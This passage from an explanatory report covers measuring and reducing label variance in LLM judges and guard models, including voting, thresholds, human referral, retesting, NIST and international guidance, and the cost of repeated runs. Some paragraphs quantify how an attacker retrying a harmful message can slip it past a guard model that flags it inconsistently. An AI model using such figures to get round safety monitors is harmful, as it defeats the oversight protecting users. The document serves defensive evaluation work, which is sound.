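The software chooses λ to reduce the variance. Suppose people find violations in 7% of the labelled sample, while the judge flags 9% of that sample and 8% overall. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 7% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 6.5%. This method needs new human labels for every model, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula can in principle reuse old ones.

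### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. A new model version, provider, prompt, threshold, parser or group of users calls for a new test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* summarises a US government report from March 2026 that recommends continuous monitoring because AI systems can change or become less accurate after deployment. It also mentions that a gradual decline can be hard to detect.

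Evaluators can quickly check a new configuration by rerunning the labelled set and counting changed labels. If two runs of the old configuration usually differ on about 10 of 1,000 items and the new one differs from it on 30, the classifier's behaviour has changed, even if accuracy is the same. Evaluators also need fresh items, since a team that keeps adjusting its prompt to pass the same test will eventually overfit the prompt to it. A random sample of unflagged messages is especially useful because users mostly complain about false alarms and rarely report harmful messages they wanted to get through.

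Upgrading to a more capable model also requires a new test. In Princeton University's study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability of agents improved only slightly.

### What each remedy fixes and costs

| Remedy | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Most random flips of short labels | Wrong leading labels; flips from server load | None, but some models don't offer it |
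| Majority vote | Flips on all but the closest items | Wrong leading labels | One model run per vote |
| Score with a threshold | A poor balance of misses and false alarms | Items the model ranks wrongly; flips near the threshold | Token probabilities and labelled data |
| Referral to a person | Mistakes on the items referred | Confident mistakes that nobody reviews | Staff time and delay |

Greedy decoding requires no extra computation, but it makes wrong labels as stable as right ones. It is also less effective at keeping labels consistent when a model reasons before giving its label.

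If the guard model flags a harmful message 90% of the time, a majority vote over five runs flags it 99.1% of the time. This would reduce an attacker's chance of getting the message through at least once in five tries from 41% to 4%, but each message would take five times the computation.

A cautious service could instead block a message if any of the five runs flags it. For a harmful message that a single run flags 40% of the time, this raises the chance of catching it to 92%, while a majority vote would lower it to 32%. But for a harmless message that a single run flags 2% of the time, the same rule raises the chance of blocking it to nearly 10%. A threshold on the score can make a similar trade-off with one run, if the model gives its verdict without reasoning and the provider offers token probabilities.

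*A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference* (Niimi, 2025) tested combining runs on the task of guessing the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Taking the median of five runs of Llama 3 8B raised its accuracy from 74.9% to 77.8% and the time per review from 5.4 to 27.2 seconds. A single run of the much larger Llama 3 70B took 64.9 seconds and was no more accurate. The comparison didn't include a greedy run, which might have achieved part of the gain without extra runs. Niimi chose the median because five votes on a five-star scale can tie, for example with two votes each for one and two stars. An odd number of votes between two labels can still tie if one vote is unreadable, so a safety service needs a rule for ties.

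Referring messages to human reviewers can correct errors that no decoding setting can fix, but only in the messages they see. In the earlier example with 288 flags per 10,000 messages, reviewers who made no mistakes would clear the 198 false alarms but still miss the 10 harmful messages that the classifier did not flag. Suppose a lower threshold catches 98 of the 100 harmful messages and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have to read 593 messages, 305 more than before, to stop eight more harmful ones. Researchers at Princeton University similarly say that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone.

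When people are deciding whether to release a model, their time is usually best spent labeling a sample of the responses. Their labels can be used to correct the rate estimated from the judge's labels, whereas greedy decoding or voting would only measure more precisely how the judge labels the responses.

### Official guidance on settings and repeats

Official guidance calls for evaluators to report their settings and repeat their runs, but it doesn't set a number of runs for a safety decision. The most specific advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that earlier called itself a network of AI safety institutes. In a July 2026 document, the network asks evaluators to record and justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, and cautions that outputs still vary at temperature 0, for example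 because of batching. It recommends running several trials per item and balancing the number against the budget.

The document also recommends that evaluators check the judge's labels against human ones on a representative sample, and weigh the tradeoffs between a judge whose output varies and a fixed rule that a program can apply. They should keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, including model versions and settings, and report confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty. They should also say how they combined several runs of an item, since a majority vote and an average measure different things.

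The document officially covers only tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of how models tend to behave and tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals. Its advice on settings, logs and judges carries over easily to these excluded tests, which include the ones most relevant to this kind of label.

The document builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Princeton University researchers say the draft separates variation between runs from variation between items, and treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that this undervalues repeated trials, because consistency is worth measuring for its own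 sake.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid under both test and real conditions, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. This reproducibility depends on the full configuration, including the provider and the parser.

NIST has continued to publish drafts on other parts of evaluation, including a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon, which it opened for comment in August 2026 (NIST, 2026). *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November, with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that the responsible NIST centre adopted in its name this year, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

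### The case against heavy repetition

Repeated runs take time and money, and *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) gives this as part of the reason few studies measure their uncertainty. Running 400 items five times under six configurations takes 12,000 calls to the model. The same money might pay for more human labels or more varied items, which would reveal mistakes that repeats can't.

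The best balance for estimating an average depends on the prices. Suppose the variance between items is a, the average variance between runs of an item is b, each new labelled item costs c and each run costs d. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from running every item about

K = √((b/a) × (c/d))

times. If human labels cost 100 times as much as a run and b is a quarter of a, K is 5. If an extra item costs no more than a run, K falls below 1 and each item needs only one run. Under greedy decoding b is close to zero, which also favours single runs, in line with Larsen's recommendation for that setting.

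This argument is convincing for a release decision that depends on an average. It is weaker for a guard model, because an attacker can search for the few harmful messages that sometimes pass, and an average over single runs doesn't identify those messages.

Evaluators can save money by repeating runs only at the deployed settings. In the example above, five runs at those settings and one at each of the five alternatives would take 4,000 calls instead of 12,000. Biskupski and Kleber first tried their judges on about 30 items per dataset and dropped the weak judges before the full test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends starting with small runs, but it leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

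Running each item three times and repeating only those whose labels vary needs even fewer runs, but it can miss harmful messages that only occasionally pass. A harmful message that passes 10% of the time will get the same label in all three runs 73% of the time, so the evaluator would usually stop too early. When the verdict is a single token and token probabilities are available, it is better to repeat the items with a small margin between the labels' probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator can use the extra runs on the harmful items, for which a single "safe" verdict does the most damage.
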